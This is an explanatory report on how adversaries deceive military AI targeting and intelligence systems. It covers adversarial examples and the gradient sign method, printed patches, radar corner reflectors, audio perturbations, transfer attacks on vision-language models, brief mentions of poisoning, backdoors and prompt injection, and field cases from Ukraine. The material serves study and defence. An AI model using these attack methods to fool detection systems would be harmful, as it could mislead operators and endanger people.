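# How adversaries can deceive and exploit military AI systems

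## What do military AI systems do, and where can an opponent interfere?

Most military artificial intelligence is built on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it to search satellite pictures and drone video, sort intercepted signals, propose targets, steer drones and advise commanders. Much of the data for this work comes from observing the enemy's vehicles, its radio traffic and the ground it occupies. The enemy can therefore influence what goes into the system, and sometimes what comes out. Counter-AI is any action meant to deceive, degrade, corrupt or learn from an opponent's AI system.

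One prominent military AI system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with the narrow job of finding objects in drone video, because the United States was recording far more footage than its analysts could watch. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day.

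### From sensor to action

A 2020 exercise on an army base in North Carolina used a simple version of the whole chain. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an AI program scanned fresh satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps looked at the image and agreed with the identification. The system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Such a report now passes through more steps.

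Target detection starts with a sensor, which may be a camera, a heat sensor, a radio receiver or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which is mounted on a moving platform and produces detailed images at night and through cloud. The sensor outputs numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. A detection model turns these into boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a score for how well the contents fit the label. On Maven's display, yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

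Someone has to choose the score above which a box counts as a target. Raising this threshold produces more false negatives (real targets that the system misses), while lowering it produces more false positives (harmless or fake objects that it reports as targets). Project Maven's early results were poor even without an enemy interfering. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, the journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Maven's first algorithms assessed each video frame separately, so boxes flickered on and off, and the drone analysts soon stopped using the algorithms.

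The next step is sensor fusion, which combines reports from different kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is there. A radar echo, a photograph and a radio signal from the same wood are together better evidence of a missile battery than any one of them alone. Manson, writing for GZERO Media (2026), counts more than 179 data feeds now flowing into Maven. Such feeds need not all come from military sources. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, can combine satellite and radar data with ship-tracking signals and social media posts, which anyone can write.

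The fused picture then goes to a decision-support system, software that combines many data sources and gives commanders assessments, target nominations or courses of action. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches a session with one. Analysts ask for targets in an area and receive a ranked list, with sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. When an analyst picks an entry and asks for strike options, the system matches available launchers or aircraft with munitions. Intelligence then arrives that the target is about to move. The system offers a new option that uses weapons already in position but has a larger blast radius, and the officers must weigh losing the target against killing more civilians.

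Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software has already structured the choice before a human makes it. Maven's speed gives that objection some support. Manson told GZERO Media that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures are for processing targets, not approving them, but an officer who checked one target a minute for 24 hours would get through only 1,440.

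After approval, a launcher fires or a unit moves. New images then show the result, and engineers may use them to train the next version of the model.

A drone may carry its own detection model for the last stretch of an attack, when jamming has cut the link to its operator. Wood and colleagues treat this "last mile targeting" separately from decision support. The difference matters for counter-AI because the human approves the attack before the final detection, so nobody is there to catch the model's error.

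### How a model learns, and how it fails

A detection model is first trained and then put to use, which engineers call deployment. In training, people label a large collection of images, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, a model with weights *w* produces the output *f(x; w)*, and the loss measures the gap between that output and *y*. Training searches for the *w* that makes the average loss over all the labelled images as small as possible. During deployment, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model receives new, unlabelled images.

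The quality of the labels depends on the people who make them. Project Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, Manson told The Wire China, and their work was inconsistent. Some became so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. The US agency that oversees part of the project now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

An image-recognition model tends to learn any feature that separates tanks from other things in its training images. That includes tracks and gun barrels, but also pale sand if most of the tanks happened to stand in a desert. Its accuracy then falls under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Maven's algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green. In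 Ukraine they failed on objects in snow. They also could not distinguish tanks with their turrets blown off, so they could not help judge whether a strike had worked. Contractors retrained them on new satellite images of Russian tanks, and detection scores recovered from between 10 and 30 percent. But retraining took time, and as Manson pointed out to The Wire China, an army is least able to wait in the opening days of a war.

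No enemy planned any of that. A person who had only seen tanks in the desert would still recognise one in the snow, because they know what a tank is and how snow changes its appearance.

An opponent who understands the weakness can exploit it crudely, by giving a vehicle an appearance that the training images rarely included. A more precise method is to use an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker leaves *w* unchanged and searches for a small change *d* such that *f(x + d; w)* is the wrong label, while a person looking at the altered image still sees a tank. Researchers have not settled why such changes exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, mentions one possible explanation, that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help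 to predict the label but do not match anything in human perception. Outside the laboratory, the attacker cannot edit pixels and needs something physical, such as an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view.

Language models add a different weakness at the decision-support stage. In prompt injection, an opponent hides text in material the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

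The attacker doesn't have to break into a computer in any of these cases. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that security testing has missed this because it traditionally looks for stolen credentials and compromised servers, while an AI system can fail its purpose with every server intact. They count a mistake as an attack only if an adversary caused the behaviour by a feasible route and the behaviour defeats something the system exists to do. By that test, Maven's failure in the Philippines was not an attack, but the same error would count as one if a tank crew had arranged the greenery to cause it.

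### Aims and methods

An opponent may want several different things from a military AI system, and they act at different points in the chain.

- Hiding acts at the sensor and the detection model, and the opponent is after a false negative. In a scenario that Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, built for the research organisation RAND, one side hunts for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, SAR and signals intelligence, and people review whatever the system reports. That arrangement gives a false positive a second look. A false negative gets none, since there is no report to review.
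- Creating false targets acts at the same two points. A decoy with a convincing shape, heat and radar echo yields a false positive.
- Misdirection works on sensor fusion and decision support, where separate reports turn into a judgement about what the enemy is going to do. One decoy is an oddity; decoys with matching radio traffic and tyre tracks look like a plan.
- Overload works on computers and on people. Suppose 100 real vehicles and 900 decoys all produce detections, and analysts have time to examine 300. If they cannot tell which to open first, they will reach about 30 of the real ones, even if no decoy fools a single analyst.
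- Stealing knowledge can happen anywhere that data, the model or its behaviour is exposed. It does no damage at the time. It makes the other attacks easier later.
- Destroying trust acts at the human decision. Staff who have chased enough phantoms stop believing the system, including when it is right, and the opponent has then removed it from the battle without touching it.

Engineers instead sort attacks by method, usually into evasion, poisoning and extraction. Evasion alters the input to a finished model. Poisoning happens during training, most commonly through data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Extraction obtains information about the model itself. In the notation above, evasion changes *x*, data poisoning changes the pairs of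 *x* and *y* that produce *w*, and extraction recovers *w* or something that behaves like it.

The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a little broader than this. It places extraction under "privacy attacks", together with attempts to recover the training data, whereas military writers, for example in The Forge, a website of Australia's defence department, tend to discuss extraction alone. For generative AI, which includes language models, the taxonomy adds prompt injection and other attacks made through prompts. It also classifies attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes the output wrong in a way that suits the attacker, and an attack on availability makes the system slow or useless. Availability attacks include a technical form of overload, the "energy-latency attack", in which the attacker submits inputs that increase the model's computing time and energy use.

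An attack's success depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design, weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals, but can send it inputs and study the outputs, or train a substitute and design an attack against that. The substitute method relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work on another. Anybody can query a commercial image service, but an opponent may be unable to query a targeting model on a classified network, and may have to rely on a substitute and on watching what the other side shoots at. Zhang and colleagues expect a real military attacker to fall somewhere between the two extremes, which Vassilev and colleagues call the grey-box case.

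Opponents will often attack something other than the model. Atlantic Council analysts list jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as ways to cut the connections that military operations depend on. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, 2025) reports that Chinese military writers divide the target into data, algorithms and computing power and recommend attacking all three at once, with physical strikes on data centres among the ways to attack computing power. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper methods often work. They left decoys for later work, so the finding covers only half of deception. Criminals also seem to prefer simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a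 case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing anything.

The drawback of jamming is that the victim usually notices. When a screen goes blank, the staff turn to their radios and maps, but they have no reason to doubt a screen that shows a tank battalion in the wrong place.

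### From a wrong label to a better position

Positional advantage means being better placed than the opponent in location, timing or knowledge, so that one's next move is more likely to succeed. US Army doctrine has a similar concept called relative advantage, which The Lightning Press' *Relative Advantages* explains as a place or situation that gives a force an opening against its enemy and so helps it towards its objective. Surprise is a related idea, which the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) describes as striking at a time or place, or in a manner, for which the enemy is unprepared.

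A detection model labels a column of decoys on the northern road as a tank battalion. The commander sends the reserve north to meet it. The opponent's real tanks advance in the south, where the reserve would otherwise have been.

To benefit the opponent, the false label had to get past fusion and human review, and the real tanks had to be ready to move before anyone corrected the mistake. An opponent who fools a model without realizing it, or who has no force ready to exploit the error, only makes the other side waste some time and perhaps some ammunition.

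Chinese forces have rehearsed the full sequence. Defense One reports that at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue side launched a night strike on Red's artillery and appeared to destroy it. Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units, and Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had misidentified them as real. By firing, Blue revealed the positions of its own guns. When it began to move them, exercise control called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The explanation of the ruse comes from the winning commander in a staged exercise, and it does not establish how much of the error was due to the AI and how much to the officers who trusted it.

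## How are systems that read images, radar and voices fooled?

### The gradient method

During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This set of rates of change is called the gradient. An attacker who has a copy of the trained model can run the same calculation on the input to find out whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. Changing the pixels so that the loss rises makes the correct label less likely.

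The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Zhang and colleagues credit to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. It takes a single step:

*x′* = *x* + *e* · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to *x*)

The sign function reduces each sensitivity to +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 if brightening it lowers the loss. The number *e* sets the size of the change, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount.

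A toy model shows why this works. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose a picture of a tank scores 0.8. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens the rest by 0.01, a change of at most three levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Each pixel then adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 less to the score, but across 10,000 pixels the score falls by 1, to −0.2, and the model no longer reports a tank.

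Random noise that moved each pixel by 0.01 would typically change the score by only about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved, because most of the pixels' contributions would cancel. A model can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail on an altered one that looks clean.

Real networks are not linear, so the gradient is accurate only close to the original image. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, but even a single step can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that sorted everyday pictures into ten classes with 73 percent accuracy. When they attacked it with full knowledge of the model, accuracy fell to 8 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

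### From pixels to paint

The toy attacker changed every pixel in the picture, including the ground around the tank. An army would have to break into an enemy drone or its network to do that to the drone's camera images, and an intruder with such access could do more damage in other ways. Without that access, the army can change only the scene in front of the camera. It controls the part of the image that its vehicle fills, or perhaps only the roof.

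Large changes to a small area can be enough. In the toy model, switching 100 pixels from black to white or white to black shifts the score by 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1, as much as the faint change to all 10,000. An adversarial patch works this way, so anyone who looks at the vehicle will see a garish pattern on it.

It is harder to make the patch work in pictures the attacker has never seen. The drone may photograph it from any side or height and in any light. A pattern computed for one photograph depends on each coloured spot falling on the right part of the image. When the camera tilts, the spots' effects on the model's score start to cancel out, as they do with random noise. The standard remedy is called expectation over transformation. At every step of the calculation, a program pastes the patch into a picture at a random angle, size and brightness, and adjusts the pattern to lower the model's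 average score over all these variations. The resulting patch is less effective in any one picture than a pattern computed for that picture, but it works in more of them.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much less effective a decal is when it must work on every vehicle and from every height. They used a simulated city seen from above and a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to vehicles. When they computed a separate two-metre roof decal for each of 24 images, the model failed on all 24 and no longer marked 26 percent of the vehicle pixels outside the decal. A single decal for all vehicles and heights succeeded on 42 percent of the same images and removed only 3 percent of the pixels outside it. Both kinds of decal used printable colours. It is therefore hard to judge an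 attack from a picture of a spectacular failure without knowing whether the pattern was made for that picture alone.

Printing and distance also limit adversarial patches. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the results 46 percent less vivid than the colours they had requested. This mattered less than one might expect, and patches restricted to the colours the printer could produce even did better against some models. Distance matters more. If each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide. If the decal's pattern is 256 dots across, about seven dots in each direction merge into every pixel, and any detail finer than a pixel is lost.

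### Patches seen from the air

To test how much of the effect remains outdoors, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. A drone photographer filmed it from up to 400 feet, both without patches and with printed patches attached to the Jeep or laid on the ground along its route. The team ran the footage through three detection models, two trained on overhead images of built-up areas and one on drone images of a Humvee in the desert. They favored the attacker by giving them full knowledge of the models and patches designed to be printable and to tolerate changes of scale.

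The patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three models when pasted digitally into the models' own training images. The outdoor results were much weaker. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the vehicle a building, but without patches all three detected it as an object in most frames. With patches, the models drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one when the camera was at 100 feet. This was a modest success, because an analyst could still find the Jeep. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

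A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which depends on the camera's lens as well as its distance. If the focal length and the distance both double, the vehicle and its patch look the same size as before. An aircraft with a long lens could therefore see a patch from miles away as clearly as RAND's drone saw it from 100 feet. The RAND team concluded that against surveillance aircraft, which fly far higher than the drone, an opponent might need patches the size of football fields and could use them only to protect something that rarely moves. This goes further than the experiment supports. The size estimate is fair for a detector that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, but not for one that needs a close view.

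*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that printed patches lowered a car detector's confidence in footage taken from somewhat higher up, at about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). Woo and Lee first tested the patches digitally, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a detector puts the right label in the right place. A computed patch on the roof reduced the score from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size reduced it to 20, so about 36 of the 50 points lost came from simply covering the roof.

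Woo and Lee also tried strips laid on the ground around the car. In the digital test, these lowered the detector's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof patch. In the street footage, the roof patch worked better, lowering confidence by 66 to 80 percent from its normal level, compared with 25 to 57 percent for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work only in a precise position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

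The table containing these outdoor figures cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean a miss, since a score that falls from 0.9 to 0.3 still produces a box if the threshold is 0.25.

Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size to separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering the roof. Against four detectors, the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate, even though the researchers had full access to one of the detectors when they designed it. Against segmentation models, it added from under 2 points to about 60. The team then stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from heights scaled down to match. None of these attacks succeeded, but there were too few photographs to rule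 out the 12.1 percent success rate predicted by the simulation, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3 percent.

None of these experiments reliably kept a real vehicle from being detected in overhead video. The evidence for people on foot is more limited. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing with computer-generated camouflage meant to deceive both a drone's detector and a human observer, and reports that it significantly lowers detection rates. Camouflage that looks natural would at least be less conspicuous than a garish patch.

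### A detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a nearly perfect patch on a moving vehicle would fail against video. If a patch fooled the model in 99 percent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still yield 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds. They consider that enough for well-designed software to follow the vehicle.

The calculation assumes, as they note, that errors in different frames are unrelated. If so, the vehicle has about a 5 percent chance of staying hidden for ten seconds (0.99 to the 300th power) and about a one in 70 million chance of staying hidden for a minute.

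But successive frames are almost the same picture. A truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves only 33 centimetres between one frame and the next, and the light, the angle and the height barely change. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. If it fails only when the camera is in one direction from the truck, the model might detect the truck continuously for three seconds and miss it for the next 297. The patch would still have a success rate of 99 percent, and the truck would have driven almost three kilometres undetected.

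Shrestha and colleagues made the same allowance when they calculated their margins of error. They resampled whole vehicles instead of single images, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. Researchers could find out how strongly errors cluster in practice by measuring the length of the gaps between detections in real footage.

The 3.3 seconds is therefore an average, and a poor guide to how long a vehicle could stay hidden. Clustering doesn't always help the attacker, because when the patch fails, the drone gets a long, clear view of the vehicle. RAND's argument against patches still holds, because it rests mainly on the Jeep, where the patches fell far short of 99 percent.

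### Infrared

An infrared camera records the radiation an object gives off, so a pattern that is vivid in daylight may not show up if the whole surface is equally warm. To fool it, an attacker needs materials that block heat or change how it appears. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes two earlier physical attacks, UNIPatch and CDUPatch, that use such properties to affect ordinary and infrared cameras at the same time.

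The paper's own method, CamoShift, targets detectors that combine visible and thermal images. These detectors rely on the warm shape and the visible shape being in the same place. CamoShift blends the visible patch into the vehicle's surface and moves the apparent source of heat to one side, so the two shapes no longer match. Adding a second sensor is less help in catching this kind of attack, because the attack disrupts the match between the two sensors.

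### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar measures how strongly objects return a radio pulse, so paint and ink don't work against it. The attacker has to add energy to the echo, either by transmitting a signal or by reflecting the radar's own. The cheap way is to use a corner reflector, which has three metal plates at right angles that send a pulse back to its source. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square metres, which makes it bright enough to obscure nearby objects.

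Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested corner reflectors in simulation. They used a version of MSTAR, a public collection of US Air Force radar images of ten types of military vehicle. This version places the vehicles in larger scenes. Their model had to find each vehicle and name its type, and it scored a mean average precision of 57 percent. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the model on vehicles with reflectors, its score recovered to 56 percent.

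They judged reflectors a poor tactic, partly because of that recovery and partly because reflectors are conspicuous. Ordinary software can find bright spots in a radar image without AI, and a bright spot may prompt the other side to send a camera. But the recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because the model was retrained and tested with the reflector at the centre of the vehicle, and an opponent could put it elsewhere.

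Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, searched for reflector positions and orientations that would fool a radar recognition model from many directions. Earlier simulated attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction and could point the reflectors at it. With four reflectors on and around the target, and full access to the model, they fooled it in 69.1 percent of cases.

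*SAIPAS* also disputes the importance of being inconspicuous. It argues that people find radar images hard to read and so probably depend on software, which gives the attacker less need for subtlety. This conflicts with RAND's view less than it first appears to, because the model in *SAIPAS* recognises targets and does not have to search a landscape for them. A cluster of reflectors may well reveal that something is there but leave the analyst unsure whether it is a tank or a truck.

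A more ambitious approach is to transmit a signal. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) subtracted a computed pattern from the bright area of each ship in radar images to fool a model that finds ships. On 100 test images, the model's mean average precision fell from 97.9 percent to 37.2 percent, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 percent. False detections of ships also rose, from about one per 23 images to one per image.

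All of this was done on finished images. A physical version, so far only proposed, would use a jammer whose signal produced the same pattern once the radar had processed it. RAND's team had already objected that a transmitter precise enough to write a chosen pattern into a radar image could also insert false objects that would deceive people, which leaves little reason to deceive only the software. The transmitter would also need to track the radar very accurately. The best answer to the objection is probably that a faint, well-placed change may go unnoticed, whereas heavy jamming is obvious to the victim.

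Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *SRAW-Attack* that radar models rely too much on the background around a target, a weakness similar to Maven's trouble outside the desert. They exploited this by warping the image slightly instead of adding anything to it.

Nobody has yet shown that these attacks work against a real radar. Lemeire and colleagues reviewed the field in late 2025 and found that every evaluation of an attack on SAR recognition had been a simulation. Outdoor tests showed that attacks on cameras were less effective than earlier results had suggested, but no one has yet run a comparable test for radar.

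### Voices

Intelligence services can use machine learning to identify speakers and transcribe speech in far more intercepted conversations than people could listen to. An opponent who expects this wants to send messages that its own side can understand but this software cannot.

The most sophisticated method in Zhang and colleagues' audio experiment is the Carlini-Wagner attack, published in 2018. It uses the gradient of a speech-recognition model to compute a layer of noise that people can barely hear but that makes the model transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice. The RAND team recorded someone saying "we plan on retreating" and altered the clip so that it sounded the same to a listener but the software transcribed it as "continue forward".

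A later test compared this attack with cruder ways of altering a recording, using Mandarin clips from 100 speakers and a model that identifies who is talking.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Sampling rate cut by 10% | 32% |

A recorder's sampling rate is the number of times per second it measures the sound. Cutting that rate by a tenth did more than four times as much damage as the computed noise, and people could not hear the difference.

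The comparison slightly understates how well computed noise works, because Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool transcription and the RAND team measured it against speaker identification. On transcription, the team found that it could succeed every time, though it took about one minute of computing for each second of audio. The crude changes are also easier to spot. When the researchers plotted the clips by their statistical properties, the quiet, static and slowed recordings formed separate groups, while those with computed noise were much harder to tell from the originals. A defender could also convert every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysing it. The 32 percent figure is for a system without that defence.

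Conditions outside the laboratory also affect audio attacks. When the team sent clips over a radio link, static made the transcription software fail on altered and unaltered clips alike. FAKEBOB, an attack published in 2021, does not need access to the model and succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of over-the-air tests. But most tests of this kind put a loudspeaker next to a microphone in a quiet room. Zhang and colleagues thought audio attacks could be approaching operational relevance, a stronger assessment than they gave patches or reflectors.

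### RAND's verdict

Based on these three sets of experiments, Zhang and colleagues concluded in December 2022 that academic research overstates the risk from hiding attacks. They also failed to reproduce some of the published attacks they tried, and suspected that the original researchers had selected their best examples. This is a reason to treat more recent laboratory figures with some caution too.

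RAND's verdict has held up fairly well for cameras looking down at vehicles. Woo and Lee's outdoor figures show that 100 feet is not a fixed limit, but they measure the detector's confidence, not whether it missed the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues' decals barely affected detectors even in simulation. For radar, the verdict is better described as untested, because RAND only simulated its reflectors. Later researchers have found more effective places to put reflectors, but they didn't test any outdoors.

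RAND did not test decoys, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference, and later work on hiding cannot fill that gap. Creating false targets may be easier for the attacker than hiding real ones, because a patch that hides a vehicle has to work in nearly every frame, while a false target only has to appear often enough to make someone look.

### When the attacker can edit the picture

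RAND's argument also assumes that an opponent has to alter the physical scene. That is reasonable for a video feed from one's own drone, but less so for systems that take in pictures from many sources. The digital attacks that this assumption excludes have also become more capable.

In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Armed forces could use such a model to describe thousands of satellite pictures. The attacker picks two images, say of a residential district and a car park, and alters the first too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the model describes the second instead.

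They did this without access to the models under attack. As substitutes they used five versions of CLIP, a widely used model that converts an image into lists of numbers representing its content. Some of these numbers summarise the whole picture and others describe small regions of it. GeoThreat measures how far the altered image's numbers are from those of the car park and then applies the sign step, with a minus in place of the plus because the aim is to reduce that distance:

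*x′* = *x* − *a* · sign(gradient of the distance with respect to *x*)

It repeats this 300 times. The step *a* is one brightness level out of 255, and no pixel may end up more than 16 levels from its original value. Each time, the method averages the distance over all five substitutes, so that the changes do not exploit a quirk of just one. In one test on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025, an older attack succeeded in 4 to 7 percent of cases with a single substitute and in 18 percent with all five.

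Fu and colleagues tested GeoThreat in both directions on 500 pairs of images from two public collections. They counted an attack as successful when a language model rated the captions of the altered image and the target image more than 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. GeoThreat succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 50.0 percent of cases in one direction and 70.6 percent in the other, compared with 29.6 and 39.4 percent for the best earlier method. It also succeeded in between 70.8 and 75.0 percent of cases against GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for satellite images, so specialisation did not protect them.

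The attack probably transfers so well because vision-language models tend to use similar image encoders, often CLIP or something like it. The encoder's output typically goes to a language model, so if the encoder encodes a housing estate as a car park, the language model will write a fluent description of a car park.

GeoThreat's test was far from an attack on a military target. The images were only 224 by 224 pixels and showed types of land such as housing, beaches and ports. A similarity of 0.5 is a lenient threshold for success. The attack also altered pixels across the entire image, which nobody could do with paint, and GeoThreat has no physical version. *AirflowAttack* (2026) attacks vision-language models that read infrared images, so interest in this kind of target is growing.

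To use it on a picture from an enemy's own satellite, the attacker would have to break in somewhere between the satellite and the model, and RAND's objection would apply in full. But some military systems already combine satellite and radar data with social media posts, and the person who posts a photograph controls every pixel of it. If the changes survive the website's compression, the attacker doesn't need a printed patch or access to anyone's network.

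## What has deceiving military machines looked like in practice?

The deceptions seen in the war in Ukraine are far cruder than the computed patterns in laboratory papers. Photographs prove that Russian crews have laid old tyres on bombers, painted zebra stripes on trucks and stood mannequins beside the road. The crews' reasons are harder to establish. It is even harder to know whether these measures fooled any machine, because neither army publishes what its software missed.

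### Tyres on bombers

On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with tyres spread over its wings and the top of its fuselage. The base is about 300 miles from Ukraine, and long-range Ukrainian drones had attacked it many times. Tyres later turned up on other types of aircraft, including the Su-34 combat jet.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to disrupt missile guidance, though some observers thought they were makeshift armour against drones. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which use an infrared camera in the last stage of flight and compare its images with stored images of the target. Ukraine's own Neptune missile reportedly had a similar seeker. Tyres would break up the outline that such a seeker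 tries to match.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave this explanation some official support in September 2024. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone presented her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but it supports only the claim that tyres can confuse some vision software. Their effect on incoming missiles remains an inference. Moore gave no error rate, did not name the models and did not describe a missile that had missed, and an image-matching seeker may not use a trained model.

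Her main concern was how long retraining takes. If a user notices the tyres and it takes six months to label new pictures and retrain the model, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break it again. How much an army gains from a new disguise depends on how quickly it can change disguises compared with how quickly the defender can retrain. If the defender needs a week to retrain and the other side repaints its trucks once a month, the model will be out of date for about seven days in every thirty. If retraining takes longer than a month, the model will always be out of date.

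### The Marines and the robot

A US test gives a clearer result because its organisers knew who was trying to get past the machine. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days teaching a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, they parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to start 300 metres away and touch it without being detected.

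All eight people reached the machine undetected. Two somersaulted the whole distance, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one approached disguised as a fir tree.

The robot had been trained to recognize walking Marines, and none of these things looked like a walking Marine. A human sentry would have checked inside a box that was crossing a road, even without having seen one do so before. The Marines only had to guess what the training data had left out, which was easy after Marines had spent six days walking around to train the robot. They needed no access to the model and no computing power.

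Scharre got the story second-hand from Phil Root, a DARPA official, and it describes one informal trial. The trial also used an experimental system with very little training. A model trained on images of millions of people crawling, falling and carrying furniture would be much harder to fool by somersaulting.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian trucks painted in black-and-white patterns began to circulate online. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified at least two designs on heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling leaf shapes. Both extended over the wheels and tyres. The style resembles the "dazzle" paint that British warships had in the First World War to make their course and speed hard for submarine crews to judge.

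The repainting coincided with Ukrainian attacks on supply vehicles. RFE/RL reported that these attacks reached up to 200 kilometres behind the front and were carried out partly with the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that costs about $6,000 and uses machine vision. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites one count of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. The paint's purpose is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, drawn mostly from Russian military bloggers. One of them described the stripes as an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

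Ordinary paint can deceive a detector because of distribution shift, the same problem Maven's algorithms had with snow. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. Familiar cues for Russian vehicles include forest green and the "Z" on many of them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint may work better than many people realise.

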